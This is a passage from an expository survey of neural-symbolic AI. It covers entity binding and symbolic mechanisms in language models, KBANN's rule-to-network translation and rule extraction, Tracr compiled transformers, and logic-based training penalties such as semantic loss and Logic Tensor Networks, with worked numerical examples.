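### Keeping track of who has what

Retrieval heads can only work if the model has already bound "ks" to A. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, had studied variable binding with prompts stating that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They found that models add a tag, which they call a binding ID, to the vectors of each pair:

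Alice + b₁, France + c₁, Bob + b₂, Thailand + c₂.

To say where Bob lives, the model finds the country whose tag belongs with his. Addition works here because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so each tag stays with its own word. When everything went into a single sum, addition couldn't distinguish "Ann sees Bob" from "Bob sees Ann". NETtalk's reserved groups of units did something similar, but the number of groups was fixed, while a transformer gets a new vector with every token.

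Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference c₂ − c₁ by averaging over many prompts, so that the particular countries cancelled out. They then added it to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's, which should make the model say that Alice lives in Bangkok. They did the same with the people's tags. The table gives the accuracy of LLaMA 30b, counting an answer as correct if it matches the original text.

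| Tags swapped | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Making the same changes with random vectors left accuracy at 97% or higher. The last row is especially convincing, because a change that merely damaged the vectors would not undo itself when made twice. Tags taken from one task also worked in others, and every sufficiently large model in the two families tested used them. However, Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model bound items by another method.

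The tags also differ from variable names in a program because the model has trouble telling apart two tags with similar vectors. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes a related weakness in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. Finding an item by its place in the order worked well near the beginning and end of the context but became unreliable in the middle. The models compensated with two other mechanisms, one that uses the content of the item's partner and one that points directly to the answer. Together the three mechanisms could retrieve items throughout the text, but none of them alone worked as cleanly as a pointer in a program.

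McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for tensor product representations in networks that nobody had designed to have them. Smolensky is one of the authors. They trained a simple model to imitate a network's internal vectors using only the formula

W(Σ filler ⊗ role) + b,

where W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. They then put the imitation in place of the original vector and checked whether the rest of the network still gave the same output. It changed little or not at all, both in small networks trained on lists and in seven language models.

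They could also edit the network's internal encoding of a sentence. After they moved "clever" from the subject's adjective role to the object's, a network that had read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. In another test, they fitted the formula without any sentence in which "scientist" was the subject, and it still worked for such sentences. This result bears on Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, because there would be no reason to expect it if the network used a separate code for each pairing of word and role. But the formula describes how a network stores a structure, and the experiments on the Differentiable Tree Machine showed that a network needs operations that respect the structure as well as systematic storage.

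### What makes the mechanisms appear

Yang and colleagues suggested that symbolic mechanisms might emerge only in models or training sets above a certain size. Model size now looks less important. In *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025) found that a two-layer model could learn abstract patterns. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks with the same design as the smallest GPT-2 on the ABA and ABB rules, and these networks developed symbol abstraction heads. The original GPT-2's lack of them therefore probably had more to do with its training than with its size.

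Li and Webb tested for a symbolic mechanism by adding the average difference in activity between the two rules to the network's activity at the example's third token. The "flip rate", the share of cases in which the network then gave the opposite rule's answer, depended strongly on how varied the training data were.

| What varied | Least varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
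| Number of examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Tokens that always play one role | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The networks in the first row's low-diversity condition failed to learn the task. The second row is more informative. If some tokens appear only in role A and the rest only in role B, a network can memorize two lists and check which one contains the example's last token. Networks trained this way scored nearly perfectly on ordinary test questions. When Li and Webb reversed the tokens' roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed, while those with larger vocabularies handled the change. A high score on familiar kinds of question therefore doesn't show whether a network has learned the rule or a shortcut. Some networks with small vocabularies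 eventually switched to a symbolic mechanism, but only after training had continued long after they were giving correct answers.

Attention was unnecessary, since a plain network without it reached a flip rate of 100%, though it took about twice as many training steps. This makes the finding more general but raises a doubt about the measure. With only two rules, a single yes-or-no feature for "the third token repeats the first" would be enough to produce a high flip rate, and few people would call that a symbol system. Moreover, Li and Webb's transformers applied the rule by rotating the vectors of the two candidate tokens so that the right one ended up where the output layer could read it, rather than by developing the symbolic induction and retrieval heads found in large models.

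### What "symbolic" means in these experiments

Yang and colleagues call a mechanism symbolic if its variables stay the same whatever fills them and act as pointers to content stored elsewhere. Both properties are central to symbolic computing, and the experiments give good evidence for both on simple tasks. Neither property implies that the mechanism is exact, that its rules are readable, or that it is sound (derives only what follows from its premises).

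The outputs of Llama's symbol abstraction heads also carry some information about the particular tokens, so its variables are not perfectly abstract. A decoder trained to read the rule from these outputs still worked on new tokens more than 98% of the time, so part of the output is close to abstract. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues thought the model probably implements "an approximate version" of the three-stage procedure. In the later version, they leave open whether it implements symbolic processes precisely or approximately. An approximation would help explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same.

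The interventions also provide little evidence about failures, because the attention analyses included only prompts that the model had answered correctly. They therefore do not show what happens in the 5% of two-example prompts that it gets wrong. Nor do they show that the same heads handle long arguments, in which each result becomes a premise for the next step.

### Altered and longer problems

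The 2024 paper *GSM-Symbolic* gave reason for doubt. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school-level word problems into templates and generated new versions with different names and numbers. Models' accuracy varied between versions of the same problem and usually fell when the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, reduced accuracy by up to 65%, and some models subtracted the five kiwis. A symbolic solver would not have helped much with this mistake, because the models had chosen the wrong equation to solve.

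These scores come from 2024 models, most of them small. Developers have since trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Mirzadeh and other Apple researchers reported that the accuracy of such models still collapsed on puzzles above a certain size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. Solving it takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs, so 10 discs need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767. Critics pointed out that the longest solutions exceeded the models' output limits, that some of the other puzzles had no solution, and that models could write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi. The collapse therefore resulted partly from making models write out every move.

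By 2026, language models had settled open mathematical problems. Lampinen (2026), in *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, points to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for almost 90 years, and notes that memorization cannot explain such a result. It is no longer plausible that these models only repeat patterns from their training data. But a model that can find a counterexample may still make mistakes when it answers a thousand variants of a routine problem. A mathematician can discard failed attempts and keep the one that works, while a user who asks a routine question usually sees only one answer.

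### The argument from scale

Some researchers conclude that separate symbolic modules are unnecessary. The best-known version of this argument is Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton argues that researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, which helped at first, but that these systems later lost to general methods that could use more computing power. Chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision all followed this pattern. On this view, hand-written rules are likely to become an obstacle as networks grow.

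The history is a good reason to be wary of building in knowledge that a network could learn. It is a weaker argument against symbolic modules themselves. Sutton's general methods include search as well as learning, and a logic engine or chess program that searches through possibilities also benefits from more computing power.

Lampinen argues that humans learn symbol manipulation with effort, by working with external systems such as written equations, rather than being born with it. With practice they internalize an approximation of these systems and can sometimes do without them. He thinks language models do much the same when they write equations or programs. As evidence, he cites experiments in which adults followed a newly taught system only 70–90% of the time. In his own study of group theory, a branch of algebra, almost no participants could consistently draw correct formal conclusions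 from examples. He also notes that DeepMind's 2024 system for the International Mathematical Olympiad, which reasoned in a formal language, did less well than its 2025 successor, which used ordinary language. The underlying models also improved over that year, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from dropping the formal language.

Leon (2025), in *A Survey of Brain-Inspired Mechanisms for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, acknowledges that the success of reasoning models has made brain-inspired ways of joining neural and symbolic processing seem less urgent. He still sees a use for them because current models need enormous amounts of data and computation and are hard to interpret.

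The main reply to the argument from scale is that learned mechanisms carry no guarantee. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 100-step argument will be entirely right only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure rises to 90%. Models can do better by checking their work, but they may miss the same mistake twice. Testing can show that failures are probably rare, but not that they never happen. If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases, provided that later cases resemble the tests. The temperature alarm's written rule, by contrast, covers every reading above 70, including those nobody tested.

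Lampinen accepts much of this, since he says that internalized symbol systems remain fallible in both people and networks. His claim is about where intelligence comes from, and he thinks a model's use of a solver or proof checker is as irrelevant to that question as a mathematician's use of algebra software. The tool matters more to an engineer, because adding it turns a unified system into a functional hybrid, and a sound checker can reject an invalid step even when the network's reasoning looks convincing.

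## Compiling rules into a network and reading them back: KBANN

A translational hybrid can start from rules that people have written, so it doesn't have to find them in examples as a network learning the ABA pattern does. Researchers can insert the rules into a network, train it and then extract revised rules. Bader and Hitzler call this loop the neural-symbolic learning cycle and note that studies often address only part of it.

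KBANN covers the whole cycle. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik developed it at the University of Wisconsin around 1990. They built it for people who have roughly correct rules and a modest number of examples, neither of which would be enough alone. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes the first two steps of the cycle in detail.

### Turning a rule into a unit

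In KBANN, each conclusion becomes a unit, and each condition becomes a link into that unit. The unit adds up the weights of the links whose conditions are true, subtracts a threshold θ, and puts the result z through the same curve as the alarm network, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A condition that must be true has a link of weight 4, and one that must be false has a link of weight −4. If P conditions must be true, the threshold is

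θ = 4 (P − ½).

Towell and Shavlik chose 4 because it worked well in trials. For the first half of the alarm rule, "above 60 and rising", P is 2 and θ is 6.

| Conditions that are true | z | Activity of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 − 6 = 2 | 0.88 |
| One | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0.12 |
| Neither | 0 − 6 = −6 | 0.002 |

If the engineer adds "and nobody is testing the heater", the new link has weight −4 and the threshold stays at 6. During a test, z is at most −2, so the unit stays off.

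A unit that joins alternatives ("or") has a threshold of 2, so one true alternative is enough to activate it. This works only if each alternative is a single condition. Suppose an alarm should sound for A and B together, or for C and D together, and all four link directly to the alarm unit. The weights of A and B must add up to more than the threshold θ, and so must those of C and D, so all four add up to more than 2θ. The weights of either A and C or B and D must therefore also add up to more than θ, and the alarm will sound for a combination that no rule covers. To avoid this, KBANN gives each alternative with several conditions its own hidden unit, such as the one for "above 60 and rising".

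Towell and Shavlik state that the new network makes the same classifications as the rules. With a weight of 4, this is reliably true only for shallow rule sets, because a unit outputs 0.88 instead of 1 for "true", and the shortfall grows with each level. In a tree of two-condition "and" rules whose inputs are all true, the units reach 0.88 on the first level, 0.74 on the second and 0.48 on the third, which is below one half. A weight of 6 would keep the third level at 0.88 but push units closer to 0 and 1, where training changes the weights more slowly.

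### Preparing the network for training

Rules written by an expert may leave out something important. The temperature rule, for instance, has no condition about the coolant pump, so a direct translation has no link from the pump for training to strengthen. KBANN therefore adds inputs that an expert considers relevant and links every unit to all the units on the next level. The extra links start with a weight of zero, so they have no effect on the output until training strengthens them. The user can also ask for extra hidden units.

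KBANN then adds a tiny random number to every weight. Two units with identical links would otherwise receive identical corrections and remain copies of each other.

The translation makes training harder because the network's initial outputs are close to 0 or 1 even when its rules are wrong. The usual squared-error method multiplies each correction by a(1 − a), where a is the output. If a is 0.02 and should be 1, this factor shrinks the correction to about 2% of what it would otherwise be, even though the error is close to its maximum. Towell and Shavlik switched to another error measure, cross-entropy, which removes this factor.

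### Finding promoters in DNA

Their main test was recognizing promoters, short stretches of DNA where an enzyme attaches before it starts to read a gene. Each example was 57 DNA letters long, with four input units per position to indicate A, C, G or T. A colleague, Michiel Noordewier, took the rules from the biological literature. The rules required certain letter patterns in two "contact" regions, about 10 and 35 letters before the start of the gene. They also required patterns thought to reflect the twist of the DNA, which is labeled "conformation" in the rules.

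The rules were much too strict. They rejected all 106 sequences, 53 of which were promoters, so they were right half the time. Translating the rules into a network and training it greatly improved their accuracy. In the leave-one-out design, the researchers trained on 105 examples, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested every example. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* (1990), which makes the data public, records the early results.

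| Method | Errors in 106 |
|---|---|
| KBANN | 4 |
| Standard network with one hidden layer | 8 |
| A biologist's hand-made method | 12 |
| Nearest neighbours (compares each sequence with the most similar known ones) | 13 |
| ID3 (learns a decision tree) | 19 |

The gap between KBANN and the standard network is only four examples. Even if the standard network also failed on all four of KBANN's errors, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. For the 1994 paper, Towell and Shavlik repeated the test with eleven orderings of the examples and ten sets of starting weights, training 11,660 networks of each kind. KBANN still came first, by a statistically significant margin. But all these runs used the same 106 sequences, so they rule out luck in the starting weights but not in the choice of sequences. The scoring was also lenient, since an example counted as an error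 only if a method got it wrong in most of the eleven trials. This lowered every method's error count, in most cases by one or two.

The rules helped more when there was less training data. KBANN needed about 15 training examples to come within five percentage points of its final error rate, while the standard network needed more than 50. On a second task, finding the points where a cell cuts out superfluous DNA, KBANN was about 20 points ahead with small training sets but two points behind with the largest. The rules for this task were sparse, and Towell and Shavlik suspect that they also kept the network from finding a solution very different from its starting point.

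Further experiments on promoters tested what the network gains from the rules. A network with the rules' structure but random weights did worse than KBANN, and no better than a standard network. Standard networks did better when they started with links only to the inputs named in the rules and a few other inputs, but they still did worse than KBANN. KBANN's advantage therefore seems to come from both the right inputs and useful intermediate concepts.

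KBANN tolerated some kinds of error in the rules much better than others. It still beat the standard network when the researchers added one irrelevant condition for every two in the original rules. It lost its advantage when they reversed 30% of the conditions or deleted much more than 10% of the rules. An expert who is unsure whether a condition matters should therefore include it, provided it is unlikely to be reversed.

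### The Core Method and CILP

KBANN builds a network with as many levels as its rules have, and it does not accept rules that refer back to themselves. In 1994, Steffen Hölldobler and Yvonne Kalinke took a different approach, which became known as the Core Method. Their network computes a logic program's consequence operator instead of copying the program's layout. This operator is a function that takes a set of statements and returns everything that follows from them in one step.

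A program might have the fact "hot" and the rules "if hot, then alarm" and "if alarm, then shut down". Starting from the empty set, the operator gives {hot}, then {hot, alarm}, then {hot, alarm, shut down}, which no longer changes. The network has one input unit and one output unit for each statement, and one hidden unit for each rule. Its outputs feed back into its inputs, so each pass applies the operator once. A single hidden layer is enough for any program of this kind, because longer chains of reasoning only need more passes.

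Bader and Hitzler explain that the network settles on the program's meaning only if the program meets certain conditions. For example, the rule "if the alarm is off, it is on" would make the network alternate between on and off forever.

The original units were either fully on or fully off. Such units suit logic, but a small change in a weight usually has no effect on their output, so backpropagation, the standard training method, doesn't work on them. In the late 1990s, Artur Garcez and colleagues built a system called CILP, which used units that respond gradually instead. They proved that the translation from rules to network still worked, and the network could now learn from examples. They later added rule extraction, priorities between rules, and modal logic, which deals with what is possible or necessary.

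### Why first-order logic is harder

All these systems use propositional logic, in which each statement is a unit with no internal parts. First-order logic also has variables, so one rule can cover every motor in a plant. If the plant has a fixed list of motors, a program can write out a separate copy of the rule for each. But a rule with three variables, each of which can stand for any of 1,000 objects, has a billion copies.

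Functions make the list of statements infinite. From "Ann is a person" and "the mother of a person is a person", it follows that Ann's mother is a person, so is her mother's mother, and so on. A network with one unit per statement would need infinitely many units.

Bader and Hitzler describe two ways around this. One is to use a finite part of the program and accept an approximation. The other is to store a set of statements in a single number. If we number the statements and write 1 for true and 0 for false, the decimal 0.101 could mean that the first and third are true and the second is false. The consequence operator then becomes a function from numbers to numbers, which a network can approximate as closely as desired for fairly general classes of programs. But statements far down the list change the number very little, so any real network will lose some of them. Proofs that such networks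 exist also came well before a practical way to build them, which Bader, Hitzler and colleagues published in 2005.

### Extracting rules from the trained network

After training, KBANN's promoter network had about 3,000 links, and its weights no longer matched the original rules. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) compares two ways of turning the network back into rules.

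An older method, SUBSET, examines one unit at a time, looks for combinations of links strong enough to switch it on, and turns each combination into a rule. The number of combinations doubles with every added link, so the search has to stop early. Even so, it produced 322 rules for the promoter network.

Their own method, MofN, looks for rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions are true". It groups links with similar weights, replaces each weight with the group's average, and removes groups that make no difference. It then retrains the thresholds and writes out the rules. For example, a unit might have a threshold of 11, three links of weight 6.1 and four of weight 1.1. Two strong links are enough to switch it on (12.2), but one strong link and all four weak ones are not (10.5). The weak links therefore never matter, and the rule is "if at least two of the three strongly linked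 conditions are true".

Towell and Shavlik judged the extracted rules by three measures:

- **Accuracy** is how often the rules are right on new examples. For promoters, the MofN rules were about as accurate as the network and clearly better than those of three systems that learned rules directly.
- **Fidelity** is how often the rules give the same answer as the network. On the training examples, the MofN rules agreed with the promoter network 99% of the time, and the SUBSET rules 87% of the time.
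- **Length** is a rough measure of how easy the rules are to read. MofN produced fewer rules than the experts had started with, and about as many conditions.

The new rules dropped the conformation patterns entirely, as another rule-learning system had done, which suggests that these patterns matter less than the biological literature had proposed. In the contact regions, the new rules often accepted a partial match, such as any three of five letters, where the original rules had required every letter.

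### How extracted rules can mislead

Rules with high overall fidelity can still fail to reproduce most of the network's errors. When the promoter network was wrong on a training example, the MofN rules gave the same wrong answer only 10% of the time. On the DNA-cutting task the figure was 31%, although overall agreement was 93%. The rules therefore usually can't explain why the network made a mistake. Accuracy and fidelity can even conflict. If a network is right in 97 of 100 cases, rules that are right in all 100 agree with it 97% of the time and explain none of its errors.

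The mismatch arises partly because extraction treats every unit as fully on or off, while the network's units can take values in between. Extraction also discards weak links, which can matter when there are many of them. Forty links of weight 0.1 add up to 4, the weight given to one condition in the original translation.

The names in the rules can also become wrong, because ordinary training doesn't keep a unit tied to its original meaning. Suppose the plant's logs contain many alarms for a stopped coolant pump. Training might raise the weight of the link from "pump stopped" to the hidden unit for "above 60 and rising" from 0 to 8. In a cold plant with a stopped pump, z is then 8 − 6 = 2, and the unit's activation is 0.88. The network correctly sounds the alarm, but the unit named "above 60 and rising" is active when neither condition is true. An extracted rule would include the pump as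 a condition but keep the old name, which would mislead anyone who read only the name.

Towell and Shavlik found that meanings usually stayed quite stable in their networks. They expected large shifts mainly where the original rules lacked a concept that the task required, as in the pump example. KBANN can freeze rules that must not change. A penalty for moving weights away from their starting values would also help, though the 1994 experiments did not use one. Both measures limit what the network can learn.

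Artificial problems with a known answer gave a more direct test. In one, the correct rule was that exactly two of six conditions must be true, and KBANN started from 15 different faulty versions of it. In seven cases, the network could not even learn its training examples. A standard network without any rules could learn the task, which suggests that a bad starting rule could prevent successful training. Extraction worked well in the other eight cases, where MofN recovered the correct rule whenever its rules classified every case correctly.

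### Extraction from other networks

MofN needs a network that began as rules, which excludes most networks in use. Craven and Shavlik removed this requirement with TREPAN, introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN feeds inputs to the trained network and uses the outputs to grow a decision tree that imitates it. The tree describes what the network does without relying on what any unit means, so shifts in those meanings are no longer a problem, but it also cannot show how the network reaches its outputs.

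Researchers still use this approach widely. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviewed 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025 that used symbolic methods to explain or constrain deep networks. Of these, 79 extracted symbolic knowledge from trained networks, 71 added it during training (in some cases only as a penalty for breaking a rule), and 123 combined neural and symbolic parts in one design. Rule sets and decision trees were still the most common form of explanation, but the number of extraction studies levelled off after 2020 while the other two groups kept growing.

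Stan and colleagues also found that studies evaluated their explanations in very different ways and seldom tested them on people. This is a serious gap because the main reason to extract rules is for people to understand them. Counting the conditions in the rules is a poor substitute for asking readers to predict what the network will do.

### Compiling programs into transformers

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) revives the first half of the cycle in a new form, by compiling short programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language designed to match the operations that transformers can perform. Tracr reserves a separate part of each token's vector for every variable. Steps that act on one token at a time become ordinary network layers, and steps that gather information from other tokens become attention heads. For example, to compute the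 share of tokens so far that are "x", one layer marks each x with a 1 and an attention head averages the marks. For "x a x b", the results are 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.5.

KBANN compiles rules to give training a better start, while Tracr is mainly meant to produce networks whose workings are known in advance. Researchers can use these networks to check whether an interpretation method finds the right program, much as Towell and Shavlik used their artificial problems.

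Compiled transformers differ from trained ones, however. Tracr often uses one number for each value that a variable can take, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 50,000 numbers just to record which token is present, while each vector in Llama-3.1 70B has only 8,192. Lindner and colleagues used training to compress some of their compiled networks. One that sorted its input remained almost perfectly accurate but encoded a variable differently from the original program, so training had changed the meaning of its parts here too.

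*ALTA* (2024), a later compiler by Shaw and colleagues, adds loops. It can produce a transformer that determines whether a sequence of any length has an odd number of 1s. Compiling such a solution is useful because ordinary training on examples can fail to find it even when the network can represent it.

Friedman, Wettig and Chen took the opposite approach in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023). They restricted a transformer during training so that they could convert it directly into a readable Python program. The program performs the same computation as the network, so it also reproduces the network's mistakes, which the MofN rules mostly failed to do. However, the network can learn only solutions that fit the restricted form.

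## Using logic as a training penalty: semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks

KBANN turns rules into units and links, but a rule can also influence a network from outside. During training, a program measures how far the network's outputs are from obeying the rule, and adds the result to the ordinary error:

total loss = error on labelled examples + w × penalty.

The weight w sets how much the rule counts relative to the data. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total. The developer drops the penalty after training, so the finished network contains no explicit rule and runs as fast as it would without one. Computing the penalty doesn't require labels, so training can also use unlabelled examples.

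A rule is either true or false, but training needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the network's outputs. Semantic loss computes this quantity from probabilities, and Logic Tensor Networks compute it from degrees of truth.

### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, treat each output as the probability that a statement is true. Suppose a network classifying a picture outputs 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.2 for "horse", and exactly one label should apply. If we switched each label on or off at random with these probabilities, three outcomes would satisfy the rule.

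| Label switched on | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only cat | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336 |
| Only dog | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.096 |
| Only horse | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.056 |

The total is 0.488. Adding up the probabilities of all truth assignments that satisfy a formula, as we did here, is called weighted model counting. DeepProbLog uses it to compute answers, but here it only guides training. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the sum, −ln 0.488, or about 0.72. It would be zero if the network were certain that one label was right and the others were wrong.

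A small increase in the probability of "cat" raises the sum, while a small increase for "dog" or "horse" lowers it. Training therefore pushes "cat" up and the other two down. The rule doesn't specify which label is right, so training favours whichever label already has the highest probability, even if the picture shows a dog.

Xu and colleagues proved that, apart from a constant factor, semantic loss is the only loss that meets a set of conditions they considered reasonable. One condition is that making a rule stricter must never reduce the loss. Logically equivalent formulas therefore always have the same loss, however they are written.

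Listing every assignment soon becomes impractical, because the number doubles with each new variable. A network that marks a route on a grid of 16 points has 24 possible edges, which allow almost 17 million combinations. Xu and colleagues instead compile the rule into a circuit in which the alternatives joined by "or" exclude each other and the parts joined by "and" share no variables. Replacing "or" with addition and "and" with multiplication then gives the exact sum, in time proportional to the size of the circuit. Each rule has to be compiled only once, but some rules are very hard to compile.

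### Digits with few labels

Xu and colleagues tested how the method performs with few labels on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They kept only 100 or 1,000 of the training labels and applied the "exactly one" rule to the unlabelled images as well. The table shows accuracy on 10,000 test images.

| Method | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the labelled images only | 78.5% | 94.3% |
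| Self-training, which treats the network's confident guesses as labels | 72.6% | 87.4% |
| Penalty for uncertain predictions, without any logic | 96.3% | 98.3% |
| Semantic loss | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Ladder network, a specialized design for few labels | 98.9% | 99.2% |

With 100 labels, semantic loss improved accuracy by 20 percentage points. But a penalty that only discouraged uncertainty improved it by 18 points, so most of the benefit came from training the network to make confident predictions on unlabelled images. Semantic loss has a clearer advantage with more complicated rules, because the uncertainty penalty has no obvious extension to them. With all the labels available, semantic loss made practically no difference (99.36% accuracy with it, 99.34% without), because a network that fits its labels already satisfies the rule.

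On Fashion-MNIST, a harder collection of clothing pictures, semantic loss raised accuracy with 100 labels from 69% to 87%, ahead of the ladder network's 81%. In both tests, the researchers set aside 10,000 images for validation. A project with only 100 labels in total could not check its settings as thoroughly.

### Logic Tensor Networks

Semantic loss, like KBANN, is limited to propositional logic, while Logic Tensor Networks accept first-order rules. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, represent each object as a vector or a larger array of numbers, such as the pixels of an image. A predicate such as "is a raven" is a network that turns this array into a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The connectives become arithmetic on these degrees, as in fuzzy logic. The version they recommend uses these formulas:

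| Expression | Degree of truth |
|---|---|
| not a | 1 − a |
| a and b | ab |
| a or b | a + b − ab |
| if a, then b | 1 − a + ab |
| for all x, a(x) | 1 − (mean of (1 − a)ᵖ)^(1/p) |
| for some x, a(x) | (mean of aᵖ)^(1/p) |

"For all" is thus a kind of average. If a statement has degrees of truth 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 for four objects, "for all" is 0.70 with p = 1, 0.54 with p = 2 and 0.22 with p = 10. As p grows, the value approaches the minimum, 0.1. In ordinary logic, one clear exception makes the rule false, so a low p suits rules with exceptions or data with errors.

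The system combines the truth values of all its formulas into one overall degree of satisfaction, and the loss is 1 minus that degree. Labels are also written as formulas, such as "image 1 shows an eight". A formula can also state partial knowledge that is hard to express in ordinary training, such as "image 1 shows an eight or a nine".

These formulas treat each part of an expression separately, so two logically equivalent expressions can get different values. If a is 0.8, "a and a" is only 0.64. Xu and colleagues met a more serious form of this problem when they tried a fuzzy penalty for the "exactly one" rule. One way of writing the rule gave a value of 1 whatever the network did, and another always stayed within 0.01 of 1, so the network could learn nothing from either. This happens easily when "or" adds two degrees of truth and caps the result at 1. For outputs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, "at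 least one label" is then fully true, and so is "not both" for every pair, although the network is far from a decision.

After training, a user can enter a new formula and read off its degree of truth. A high value doesn't show that the formula follows from the rules, because another network might satisfy the rules equally well and make the formula false. Badreddine and colleagues therefore search for such a network by training one to keep the rules satisfied while lowering the formula's degree of truth. Finding one disproves the inference. If the search fails, they assume the inference holds, but training can miss a counterexample, so the method isn't sound in the way a logical proof is.

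### How a rule can reward a false premise

The choice of formula for "if" matters a great deal. van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, illustrate this with the rule "all ravens are black". Let a be the degree to which an object is a raven and c the degree to which it is black. Suppose the network gives a = 0.1 and c = 0 for a green leaf. The sensible correction is to lower a.

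The table shows how strongly four versions of "if" push each value during training. A plus sign means an upward push. The last column gives the accuracy of a network trained with each version in an experiment with MNIST digits, where a network trained without rules scored 95.2%.

| Version of "if" | Truth of "if raven, then black" | Push on "black" | Push on "raven" | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
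| Gödel | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | +1 | 0 | 90.5% |
| Goguen | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a | +10 | 0 | 93.6% |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 − a + c, but at most 1 | +1 | −1 | 96.0% |
| Reichenbach | 1 − a + ac | +0.1 | −1 | 96.3% |

The Gödel and Goguen versions would train the network to classify the leaf as black. The Reichenbach version, which Badreddine and colleagues use, mostly makes the right correction, but it can go wrong when the network is less certain. If "raven" starts at 0.6 and "black" at 0.5, following the gradient until the rule is fully true raises "black" to 1 but lowers "raven" to about 0.33. The network's output changes from probably a raven to probably not, because a rule with a false premise counts as true and lowering "raven" therefore helps satisfy it. Semantic loss has the same weakness. Only "raven and not black" breaks the rule, so the rule's weighted model count is also 1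 − a + ac.

In the experiment, 1% of the training images had labels. The rules stated, for example, that two images of a zero show the same digit, and that an image showing the same digit as a zero is also a zero. The Łukasiewicz and Gödel versions adjust the conclusion in the same way and differ only in that Gödel never lowers the premise. The 5.5-point gap between them suggests that lowering premises is important to what the network learns from the rules.

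Lowering the premise is also usually correct, since most things are not ravens and most pairs of digits are not two zeros. With the Reichenbach version, 98% of the push on premises went in the right direction. But "both images show a zero" is false for about 99 random pairs in 100, so a program that always lowered such premises would do just as well. The rule is mainly about the rare cases in which the premise is true, and these contribute little to training.

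The best combination of operators and rules reached 98.0%. It mixed formulas from different fuzzy logics, so it no longer satisfied the usual laws of logic. Adding the rules increased training time from 35 minutes to almost two hours. Van Krieken and colleagues acknowledge that specialized methods for scarce labels did better.

Badreddine and colleagues partly address the problem of false premises by averaging only over objects that meet a stated condition. In one of their examples, two of three objects meet the condition, and the conclusion has degrees of truth 0.7 and 0.8 for them. The ordinary "if" counts the rule as fully true for the third object and gives an average of 0.83. The restricted version gives 0.75, because objects to which the rule does not apply no longer raise the average. However, the system must be able to decide the condition outright, for example from a person's recorded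 age. If a network judges whether something is a raven, the developer must first turn the network's answer into a yes or no, and training cannot improve that answer through the condition.

### Why a low penalty is no guarantee

A trained network usually has to turn its probabilities into definite answers, for instance by accepting every label above 0.5. The outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 then give one label, as the rule requires. If the 0.6 for "cat" were 0.45, the network would give no label and break the rule, yet the semantic loss would rise only from 0.72 to 0.77. A low average loss can also include an output that will probably break the rule. A hundred outputs that each have a 96% chance of obeying the rule have an average loss of 0.041, but the average is almost the same, 0.040, when 99 of them have a 99% chance and one has a 5% chance.

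Xu and colleagues measured how often this matters, using two tasks with complicated rules and fully labelled data. In the first, a network had to find the shortest path between two points on a grid with some edges missing. In the second, it had to predict a person's ranking of four types of sushi from their ranking of six others.

| Share of test cases | Paths: no penalty | Paths: semantic loss | Rankings: no penalty | Rankings: semantic loss |
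|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer obeys the rule | 7.0% | 69.9% | 2.7% | 55.3% |
| Whole answer is right | 5.6% | 28.5% | 1.0% | 13.6% |

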